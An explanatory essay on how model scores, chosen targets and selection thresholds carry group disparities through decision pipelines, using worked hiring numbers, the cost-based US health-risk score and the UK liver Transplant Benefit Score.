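# How a model's output sets priorities and carries bias through a decision pipeline

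## From a model's score to a decision about a person

A decision pipeline is a series of stages, carried out by models or people, in which each stage's output limits or informs the next. Employers, hospitals, lenders, courts and public agencies tend to build one when they have more cases than their staff can study closely. A statistical model gives every case a score, somebody turns the scores into a list, staff look at some of the cases on the list, and the organisation records the results. People at a late stage usually see only the cases that earlier stages let through, so an early difference in treatment can determine much of the outcome before anyone has met the applicant, patient or claimant.

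*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) formally defines a pipeline as a decision function for each stage and, between stages, a rule for which results allow a case to continue. A case that fails the rule receives no further decisions. In a filtering pipeline, each stage makes a yes-or-no decision, and only cases that get a yes continue. Some pipelines also carry earlier results forward. A parole board, for example, knows both the defendant's risk score and the sentence that followed. Mortgage lending has a loop, because a credit score helps decide who gets a loan and past loan decisions go into the credit score.

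### An invented hiring case

Suppose a firm has five identical vacancies and 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In each group, 100 people could do the job well. The firm can't know this, but we assume it here so that we can do the arithmetic. The firm has trained a model on past employees' records, and the model scores each applicant as having an 80%, 20% or 0% chance of being qualified. The recruiter's capacity, meaning the number of cases the stage can handle, is 100 files to read and 20 people to interview.

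| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 1,000 applications | 1,000 scores | 500 | 500 |
| Shortlisting | 1,000 scores | 100 names, all with a score of 80% | 55 | 45 |
| Interviewing | 100 files, with scores | notes on 20 interviews | 12 | 8 |
| Hiring | notes on 20 interviews | 5 hires | 3 | 2 |
| Recording | scores, notes, and later the hires' work reviews | training data for the next model | 3 with reviews | 2 with reviews |

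This pipeline filters applicants in stages, and its records are then used to train the next model. The shortlist contains 80 of the 200 qualified applicants. The second stage removed the other 120, and the recruiter can't recover them at the interview stage, however careful the interviews are. The firm will learn how five people do the job, but for the other 995 it has only a score and, in fifteen cases, some interview notes. If the training data for the next model labels everyone the firm turned down as unsuitable, it will mislabel at least 195 qualified people.

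### Predictions, decisions and what selection brings

A score of 80% is a prediction that about 80% of people with such an application turn out to be qualified. Inviting the 100 highest scorers is a decision, and it depends on factors outside the model, such as the recruiter's schedule. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, observed that in courts, medicine and online advertising, the algorithm's estimate is often only an "input" to a larger process that makes the overall decision. There may be no fixed rule connecting the score to the decision. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives this as one reason to separate the aim of a fair model from the aim of just decisions, because there is no formal decision process to analyse when staff read a score and make up their own minds.

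When there is a rule, it is often a threshold, the score above which a case moves on. Moving the threshold can change which group does better. If the firm had room for 700 names and accepted everyone with a score of 20% or more, its list would hold 335 people from group A and 365 from group B, including every qualified applicant. Group B would then do better, although group A did better at the higher threshold with the same scores.

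Who is harmed by a wrong decision also depends on whether selection is a benefit or a burden. An interview or a place in a care programme is a benefit, so the person harmed most is the one who deserved it and was passed over. Being investigated for welfare fraud is a burden that does the most harm to honest claimants flagged by the score, and a group with a high selection rate is worse off. A fairness measure that suits one kind of selection can therefore miss the main harm in the other, or identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

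### Four measures, with small numbers

The model's three scores divide the applicants as follows.

| Score | Group A: people | Group A: qualified | Group B: people | Group B: qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55 | 44 | 45 | 36 |
| 20% | 280 | 56 | 320 | 64 |
| 0% | 165 | 0 | 135 | 0 |

Scores are calibrated when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Kleinberg and colleagues use a stricter form, in which the outcome must also match the score, so about 80% of the people with a score of 80% should be qualified. The invented model meets this standard exactly, since 44 of 55 and 36 of 45 are both 80%, and the lower scores also match their outcomes. Calibration lets the recruiter read a score the same way for everybody. Without it, Kleinberg and colleagues note, anyone using the scores has an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently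 according to group.

Equal opportunity means that qualified people are selected at the same rate in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced it as a relaxation of equalized odds, which also requires unqualified people to be selected at equal rates. The shortlist fails both conditions. It includes 44 of the 100 qualified people in group A and 36 of the 100 in group B, along with 11 of the 400 unqualified people in group A and 9 of the 400 in group B. So a perfectly calibrated model, applied to two equally qualified groups with a single threshold, still gives a qualified member of group B a worse chance. This happens because the model sorts group A more sharply, as the table shows, placing more of its members at the top and bottom and more of group B in the uncertain middle. The difference could arise if the firm's old records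 contained mostly people from group A.

Testing for equal opportunity requires knowing which of the people the firm rejected were qualified, but the firm's own record covers only its five hires. The impact ratio is much easier to calculate because it uses only selection rates. *The Rules of the City of New York* defines it, for audits of hiring software, as one category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. In the city's example of a selection rate, 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, which gives 40%. In the invented case, the shortlisting rates are 11% for group A and 9% for group B, so group B's impact ratio is 9 divided by 11, or 0.82.

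The long-standing US test of whether 0.82 is acceptable is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978. The shortlist passes narrowly, since with 56 names from group A and 44 from group B the ratio would have been 0.79. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a gap too small to break the rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a gap large enough to break it may not if it rests on small numbers and chance could explain it.

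The Guidelines may be rescinded. A Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 concluded that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions, and the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed its references to them from the rules for federal hiring. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the commission's proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. Even if they are rescinded, the ratio can still be calculated, and New York City's definition remains in the city's own rules.

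The measures can also conflict with one another. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score cannot be calibrated within each group and also have balanced errors unless the groups have equal base rates (the same share of people who are qualified, or ill, or who reoffend) or prediction is perfect. Errors are balanced when qualified people receive the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people do too, which generalises the idea of equal error rates. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its qualified members and *y* that of its unqualified members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, or *p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means prediction is perfect. The theorem also has an approximate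 version, so aiming for approximate fairness does not avoid the conflict.

A model can meet all the conditions when base rates are equal, but it won't necessarily do so, as the invented model shows. Giving all 1,000 applicants a score of 20% would meet them, but those scores wouldn't help in drawing up a shortlist.

The same conflict arose over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Critics argued that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants. Later analyses found its scores equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be correct, and choosing which measure of fairness to use means deciding which error matters more in court.

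### Three meanings of "neutral"

A developer who calls a scoring model neutral may mean only that its inputs include no protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Leaving the attribute out does little by itself, because other inputs can act as proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for it, such as a postcode for ethnicity or a gap in employment for sex. Hardt and colleagues call these "redundant encodings" and judge the approach ineffective for that reason. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues also covers scoring rules that have no access to a person's group. The invented model could have produced its gap of 44 to 36 without receiving a label for A or B. Removing the attribute from the inputs also doesn't affect the later stages, where a recruiter meets the candidates and can usually see the attribute.

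The claim may instead be that the model is equally accurate for each group. We can check this, and the invented model nearly passes. Treated as a set of guesses about who is qualified, the shortlist is right about 433 of the 500 people in group A and 427 of the 500 in group B, or 87% and 85%. Most of those correct guesses are rejections of unqualified people, 389 in group A and 391 in group B, so the totals barely reflect the difference that a qualified applicant would care about. Overall accuracy also does not show which mistakes the model makes, whether they fall near the threshold, or what happens to them afterwards, and an employer who loses a good candidate at the shortlist never finds out about the mistake.

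Or the developer may mean that average selection rates have passed an audit, as the shortlist's did at 0.82. But matching rates can hide a difference in how qualified the selected people are. Hardt and colleagues point out that a firm could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another in equal proportions. This can happen without any intent when there is little training data on the second group. The shortlist would then look even, but the second group would do worse at the interview. Averaging over many vacancies can also hide bias, because a gap in favour of group A in one job can cancel a gap in favour of group B in another.

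A passing ratio at one stage also does not cover the later stages. The recruiter interviewed 12 of the 55 people shortlisted from group A and 8 of the 45 from group B, a ratio of 0.81, which also passes. One in four interviewees from each group was hired. But over the whole process, three of 500 applicants from group A were hired and two of 500 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.67, well under four-fifths. Bower and colleagues have worked out formally when fair stages produce a fair pipeline.

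With only five hires, this figure is very weak evidence. One different choice at the last interview would have reversed it, and the Guidelines' exception for small numbers applies. If the firm ran the same process a hundred times and hired 300 people from group A and 200 from group B, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. In such cases, under the Guidelines' "bottom line" approach, enforcement agencies look first at the total selection process and, if it has an adverse impact, expect an evaluation of the separate components. An audit of the shortlist alone would have found no adverse impact.

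### Disparity and bias

All of these figures measure disparity, a difference in outcomes between groups. Bias, in the sense used here, is a difference that the purpose of the decision does not justify. Suppose that fewer people in group B hold a driving licence. If the firm is hiring van drivers, a lower selection rate for group B resulting from this is a disparity that the job justifies. If the firm is hiring bookkeepers and the model favours licence-holders because past employees happened to drive, the same numbers are evidence of bias. Under the Guidelines, adverse impact similarly counts as discrimination "unless justified", normally by a study showing that the selection procedure relates to the job. Where two procedures serve about equally well, the Guidelines state that the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

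Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026) do not make this distinction. In *Bias in AI systems*, they call a system biased if any widely accepted fairness metric shows a disparity for a protected attribute. Anyone with the data can apply this definition, but it covers nearly every imperfect score for groups with different base rates, because Kleinberg and colleagues showed that such a score must fail on either calibration or balanced errors. An auditor can therefore use the definition to decide where to look, but not to distinguish the case of the van drivers from that of the bookkeepers.

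Hardt and colleagues showed that situations with different causes, which people would judge differently, can produce identical statistics on scores, outcomes and group membership. No test that uses only these data can tell such situations apart, so somebody has to examine what the model relies on and argue about whether the job, the treatment or the inquiry calls for it. That argument should also cover the choice of what the model predicts, because a score can predict its target accurately and still serve the purpose badly. Ahmad and colleagues describe an American health-risk score that used the cost of care in place of the need for it and underestimated how ill Black patients were.

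## What the model is trained to predict

Before training a scoring model, the developer has to pick a target, the quantity the model will learn to predict. The model's purpose is usually broad, such as finding the patients who need more care, and records don't measure that directly. So the developer picks a quantity the records do contain. If that quantity relates to the purpose differently in two groups, the model will rank one group too low, and predicting the quantity more accurately won't fix this.

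The best-known example is an American health-risk score that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had access that outside researchers rarely get to a commercial model's inputs, scores and target, as well as to patients' later outcomes.

### A score for extra care

Hospitals and insurers used the model to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. The study used one large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, covering insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White.

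The model calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it sent the patient's doctor some background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Test results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

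To measure the effect on places in the programme, the researchers simulated a series of swaps. They replaced a healthier White patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures the size of the disparity, and a better model would probably not reach it. The swaps relied on the conditions patients actually had that year, which cannot be known in advance, and they moved places only from White patients to Black patients, so sicker White patients below the 97th percentile did not gain places.

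### Why the score was calibrated for cost but not for health

The model was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. It did this well for both Black and White patients, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

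The problem was that spending differed by race among patients who were similarly ill. Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Differences in which conditions patients had explained some of this gap, but it was still $1,144 when the specific conditions were held constant. Black patients had lower spending on inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

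A simplified calculation shows how these two facts produce the disparity. Suppose that each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a patient's costs, and that Black patients cost $1,800 less at every level of illness. A White patient with four conditions would then cost $8,000, while a Black patient with four conditions would cost $6,200 and rank lower. Black patients would need an average of 4.9 conditions to reach $8,000. A model that predicted cost perfectly would reproduce this gap. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

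Let *R* be the score, *C* the later cost and *H* the later state of health. The model came close to satisfying E[*C* | *R*, Black] = E[*C* | *R*, White], which is calibration for cost. The programme needed the same equation to hold with *H* in place of *C*, which calibration for cost does not guarantee.

The study could not establish exactly why spending differed. Lack of insurance can't be the reason, but poverty can still keep insured people from care if they live far from a clinic, have trouble getting there, or can't get away from work or children. Relations with doctors may matter too. In a trial the researchers cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The model learned the resulting spending pattern, whatever its causes.

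Comparing selection rates would have misled an auditor here. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, because they were much sicker on average (1.90 active conditions against 1.20). The hospital was therefore selecting them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. An auditor working only from those rates would have calculated an impact ratio of about 0.63 for White patients and looked for bias against them.

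### Three other models and a correction

The researchers then trained three models on the hospital's data, again without race, changing only the target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions active in the year. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, in data held back from training.

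| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform fairly similarly on the usual measures. The cost model even captured slightly more of the avoidable costs than the model trained on chronic conditions. A developer choosing on predictive accuracy could reasonably pick any of the three, yet the Black share of the top group almost doubles from the first row to the last. Switching to chronic conditions lowers the selected patients' share of all spending from 16.5% to 12.1%, which is a drawback for a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money.

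Avoidable cost is a better target for the programmes than total cost, even for an administrator interested only in money. There is a case for total cost, since one aim of the programmes was to reduce spending and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the most savings. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the evidence is that such programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that end in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up.

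The doctors who reviewed patients from the 55th percentile upwards could have corrected the ranking. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. In simulations, choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not significantly different in the paper's statistical test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore made very little of the correction that the list allowed, although enrolment also depended on administrative factors that the simulations left out, such as which practice a patient attended. Experiments on human review provide more evidence about why people stay close to a score.

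After the researchers finished their analysis, they contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 insured patients. The developer found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. The two teams then kept the sample, inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

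The 84% comes from a test on stored records. It shows that most of the disparity came from the target, since nothing else in the model had changed. It does not measure any change in which patients got a nurse, because when the paper came out in October 2019, the researchers and the company were still planning to build the improvements into a later version.

### The Transplant Benefit Score

A developer can also choose roughly the right quantity but measure it over too short a period. Critics say the United Kingdom's system for offering donated livers does this. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ donation, introduced a national scheme that ranks most adults on the waiting list by a Transplant Benefit Score. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre prioritised patients by estimated need.

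The rules in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), which took effect on 3 October 2025, define the score as the difference between the patient's predicted survival time with the liver on offer (utility) and without a transplant (need). The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, and six about the donor.

The score applies to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem tests. Super-urgent patients and several smaller groups come first. A random rule then sends about 90% of livers to the list ranked by score and the rest to patients with less common conditions, ranked by waiting time. The highest-scoring patient of a suitable weight and blood group gets the offer. The patient's centre may decline it but may not give the liver to another of its patients. A British surgeon who receives an offer for a named patient therefore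 lacks the American doctor's freedom to enrol someone well below the top of the list.

Centres choose the recipient when a liver comes from a donor who died after the heart stopped, and they have some choice over livers that several patients have turned down. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors since the scheme began. About 2,400 livers went to patients through named offers based on the score.

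### How a five-year horizon holds back younger patients

The survival predictions stop at five years. If *S*₁(*t*) is the chance that a patient is alive *t* years from now with the transplant, and *S*₀(*t*) the chance without it, the benefit is the area between the two curves from *t* = 0 to *t* = 5. The benefit therefore excludes any life gained after the fifth year.

Take two invented patients and suppose, for simplicity, that we know exactly how long each will live.

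| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 27 | 11 |
| Gain counted over 5 years | 2 | 4 |
| Gain counted over 10 years | 7 | 9 |
| Gain counted over 15 years | 12 | 11 |

The younger patient gains far more from a transplant over a lifetime, but over five years both patients are counted as surviving the whole period after the transplant, so the order depends only on who would die sooner without one. The younger patient ranks lower because they are more likely to survive the wait. Doubling the horizon to ten years doesn't change the order, because with a transplant both patients would still be alive then. In this example, the younger patient moves ahead only when the horizon passes 14 years.

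Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that predicted survival with a transplant is about four and a half years out of a possible five for most groups of patients. Since this part of the calculation hardly varies, a score designed to measure benefit mostly measures need.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, asks the transplant service to review the weight the score gives to age. It quotes a modelling study that *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* published in 2024. The study calculated scores using the records of patients whom the transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, with synthetic data to fill in the rest. Patients aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 or over had equally severe liver disease, but the older group's median score (in effect, days of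 life gained) was 1,317 and the younger group's was 706. Predicted survival after a transplant differed by only 26 days between the groups. Predicted median survival without a transplant was 263 days for the older patients and 861 days for the younger ones.

Some older patients could therefore reach a score likely to bring an offer before they were ill enough to meet the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients would have needed very severe disease to do so. These are modelled scores based largely on one unit's patients, and they don't show how many younger people went without a liver. They also don't establish the liver specialist Palak Trivedi's stronger claim that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Narayanan and colleagues quote that claim from a 2023 *Financial Times* investigation.

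In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned the designers that a five-year cap would undercount what younger people stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues say the designers chose five years because data with longer follow-up were not readily available. They add that public explanations of the score focus on its inputs, although what the model is trained to predict often matters more for fairness. The current rules, for example, list all 22 input characteristics but do not mention the five-year limit.

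However, a longer horizon might not help every young patient. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people with and without transplants over a longer period. The gain in survival was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 years for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 years for those aged 70 or more. The youngest adults gained less than people in their fifties and sixties because they lived longer without a transplant, 7.6 years on average. But these averages also include survival only up to a limit, so they leave out some of the later years a young recipient would live.

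### The transplant service's reply

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims, to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce the number of people who die waiting. These aims can conflict. A score that covers only five years suits the aim of preventing deaths on the waiting list, because it favours the patients likely to die soonest, but it is a poor guide to how many years a liver will add to a patient's life.

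*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the designers built separate models of survival on the waiting list and survival after a transplant, then simulated who would get livers under each model and under the combined score. In the first two years after the scheme began, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplantation got no worse. Livers shifted from younger to older patients, but death rates also became more equal across the age range. Defenders of the score can fairly argue that the previous system had put older patients at a disadvantage.

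The longer-term results are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, in the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adult patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. This period includes the pandemic, when the service suspended score-based offers for several months and some centres temporarily closed. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

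The service has also accepted that the scheme needed review. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute to a review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* later announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the modelling study on age. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the review's recommendations, strongly agrees that the scheme has to change. But *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (July 2026) still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the basis for offers.

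### Would it be better to predict need?

In the American case, predicting chronic conditions instead of cost reduced the disparity, but a count of recorded conditions is an imperfect measure of need. A condition gets into the records only after somebody diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances of a diagnosis. In the data that Obermeyer and colleagues used, Black patients averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.9, although the Black patients were sicker. The count may therefore understate how ill Black patients were. It also gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure.

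The same problem arises wherever the records depend on how people or institutions behave. The paper's examples are policing and hiring tools. Policing tools predict recorded crime, so their predictions reflect where the police already look. Hiring tools may learn from supervisors' ratings, including any prejudice in them.

Records of how patients fared can mislead too, because they include the effects of treatment. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that predicted a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals sent those patients to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who should go to intensive care would have denied them the treatment that kept their risk low.

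The first version of the liver scheme's score predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, which lowered the cancer patient's apparent need. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter in *The Lancet*, reported that cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and differences between the two groups may have produced the implausible prediction. The service updated the estimates in October 2022.

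In a published reply to the letter (cited in a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues), Raj and colleagues argued that younger people with cancer often have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen their predicted survival.

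Even a perfect measure of need may not identify the people whom selection would help most. Suppose a care programme has one place left. Without it, a patient with advanced heart failure has a 60% chance of an emergency admission this year, and a patient with poorly controlled diabetes has a 40% chance. The programme would cut the first risk to 55% and the second to 20%. Ranking by need gives the place to the patient with heart failure, but the other patient would benefit four times as much. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, the health systems using the commercial model assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. If that assumption is wrong, a better measure of illness will improve the ranking by need but may not direct places to the patients who would benefit most.

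In liver transplantation, the assumption can fail for patients at the top of the list. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* notes that most countries have traditionally selected patients by urgency. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* calls this the most reasonable approach where livers are very scarce, but warns that without an upper limit on severity, some livers will go to people too ill to have much chance of surviving after the operation. British planners simulated the options before adopting the current scheme. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population.

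Benefit is harder to predict than need because it is the difference between a patient's outcome with treatment and without it, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. A hospital could estimate the benefit of a care programme by assigning some places at random among similar patients and comparing the outcomes of those who got a place with those who didn't. Few doctors would accept random assignment for liver transplants, because patients may die without one, so estimates of benefit have to come from comparing patients who did and didn't get a transplant but who also differ in other ways.

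Somebody also has to decide what counts as a benefit. The patient groups behind PSC Support's statement want the score to include quality of life on the waiting list. One patient they quote waited more than three years for a liver and was too ill to work by the second year. A score based only on survival takes no account of those years. But Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting years of life for their quality has the side effect of giving disabled people lower priority.

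## How ranking and limited capacity enlarge small differences in scores

A better target improves the scores, but an organisation still has to decide how to use them. Two employers with the same model and the same applicants can reach very different outcomes if one advances half of them and the other advances one in thirty. That proportion usually depends on capacity, such as how many people the recruiter can interview or how many nurses the care programme employs.

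### One gap in scores, three thresholds

Suppose the scores in two groups follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and the averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. This gap is small enough that a person picked at random from the lower-scoring group outscores one picked at random from the other group about 44% of the time. The table shows what happens with 500 people in each group as the number of places shrinks.

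| Places at the next stage | Higher group selected | Lower group selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 460 | 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| about 85 | 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| about 24 | 3% | 1.9% | 0.62 |

Only the first row passes the four-fifths rule, although the model and the people are the same in all three. The American hospital's threshold, at the 97th percentile, is close to the one in the bottom row.

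The impact ratio falls as the threshold rises because, on a bell curve, the number of people from the lower group shrinks faster at higher scores than the number from the higher group. At a score *s* standard deviations above the higher group's average, there are e^(−0.2*s* − 0.02) people from the lower group for each person from the higher group. That is 0.98 at the higher group's average, 0.76 at the threshold for its top 10% and 0.67 at the threshold for its top 3%. A stricter threshold therefore excludes more of the scores where the groups are nearly balanced. With a threshold that passed only 1% of the higher group, the impact ratio would be 0.58.

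The four-fifths rule allows a smaller gap between two groups' average scores when an employer selects a smaller share of applicants. If the employer selects half of the higher-scoring group, the gap can be up to 0.25 standard deviations. The limit is 0.12 if the employer selects 10% of that group, and 0.10 if it selects 3%. So a vendor can't promise that a model will satisfy the rule without knowing what share of applicants the customer will select.

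*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that 58.3% of White applicants passed the hiring vendor pymetrics' screening, as did 56.8% of Hispanic or Latino, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, which compares Black with White applicants, is 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's cutoff of 0.8. But the ratio could fall below that cutoff if fewer applicants were selected. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in each group, which we can't determine from the pass rates alone, the Black and White averages would differ by about 0.15 standard deviations. An employer who used the same scores to select 10% of White applicants would then have an impact ratio of 0.77.

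Strict thresholds also make a disparity harder to prove. In the first row of the table, 250 people from one group and 210 from the other get through, a difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the last row the numbers are 15 and 9, a difference that chance could easily explain. The row that passes the four-fifths rule therefore has the strongest evidence of a disparity. Under the US Guidelines, reproduced in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), agencies may consider evidence from "a longer period of time" when the numbers are too small to be reliable. An employer who fills a few posts at a time may therefore have to pool several years of records.

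The impact ratio is only one way to read the table. The lower-scoring group gets about 40 fewer places than the higher-scoring group at the generous threshold, but only about six fewer at the strictest. An auditor who compared rejection rates might conclude that the strictest threshold was the fairest, since it rejects 98% of the lower group and 97% of the higher, compared with 58% and 50% at the generous threshold. If selection meant a fraud investigation, members of the higher-scoring group would be investigated 1.6 times as often as members of the lower-scoring group at the strictest threshold.

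Groups with the same average score can also be selected at different rates. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a selector who sees each candidate's true quality plus some random error. The error is larger for one group, so that group's scores are more spread out. Suppose their standard deviation is 1.2 times the other group's. A threshold at the shared average selects half of each group. A higher threshold that selects 3% of the narrower group selects 5.9% of the wider group, while a lower one that selects 75% of the narrower group selects only 71% of the wider group. The invented firm's two lists showed the same reversal, although there the wider spread came from better information, not error.

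### Attention along a ranked list

People who use a ranking tend to look at the top more than the bottom, even when the ranking has no formal threshold. Researchers call this position bias. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines a position's bias as the fraction of users who examine the item there. Researchers can measure this fraction directly with eye-tracking or estimate it indirectly with experiments that swap items between positions.

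Work on fair exposure, meaning a fair division of this attention, goes back to *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018). The paper's example is a website that shows employers six applicants for a software job. Each applicant's score is the share of employers who would find that applicant suitable. Attention falls with position *j* as 1/log₂(1 + *j*), a formula that search engine designers often use.

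| Position | Applicant | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The women's average score is 0.76 and the men's is 0.79, a difference of about 4%, but the women get 45% less attention on average (0.39 compared with 0.71). Singh and Joachims give the shortfall as 30%, which is close to the absolute difference of 0.32. Attention drops most steeply between the first two men. The second man's score is only 0.01 lower than the first's, but he gets more than a third less attention. Singh and Joachims add in a footnote that the women's lower scores could come from 3% of employers being biased against them.

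*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) describes two ways to define a fair division of exposure. The first requires both groups to have the same average exposure, which would be 0.55 each in this example. The second requires exposure in proportion to merit, so the women should get 96% (0.76/0.79) of the men's exposure. They get 55% of it, so the ranking is unfair under both definitions.

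These figures depend on the attention formula, which is a convention, not a measurement of recruiters' attention. Exposure would be equal if every employer read all six files with equal care, but the women would get none if every employer read only the first three. A threshold is the extreme case of position bias, because files above it get full attention and files below it get none.

Attention is also only a proxy for what applicants want from a ranking. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) points out that equal exposure may not bring equal income, because the same amount of attention can bring more income in some cases than in others. Views that don't lead to an interview don't help a job applicant, so an audit should follow people as far as the interview where possible.

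An audit that checks only scores can miss problems in the ranking. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used language models to write CVs for 100 invented candidates, then made nine altered versions that added signs of characteristics such as sex, age or disability while keeping the qualifications fixed. They ranked the CVs against five job descriptions. The shifts in score stayed within tolerance for every version, as did the share of candidates who kept their place on the shortlist. But results were borderline for how many places candidates moved and for how well the ranking put qualified people near the top. When many candidates have nearly the same score, a tiny change in score can move one of them many places. One borderline result was for the neutral CVs, however, so these measures can also detect faults unrelated to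 a protected attribute. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

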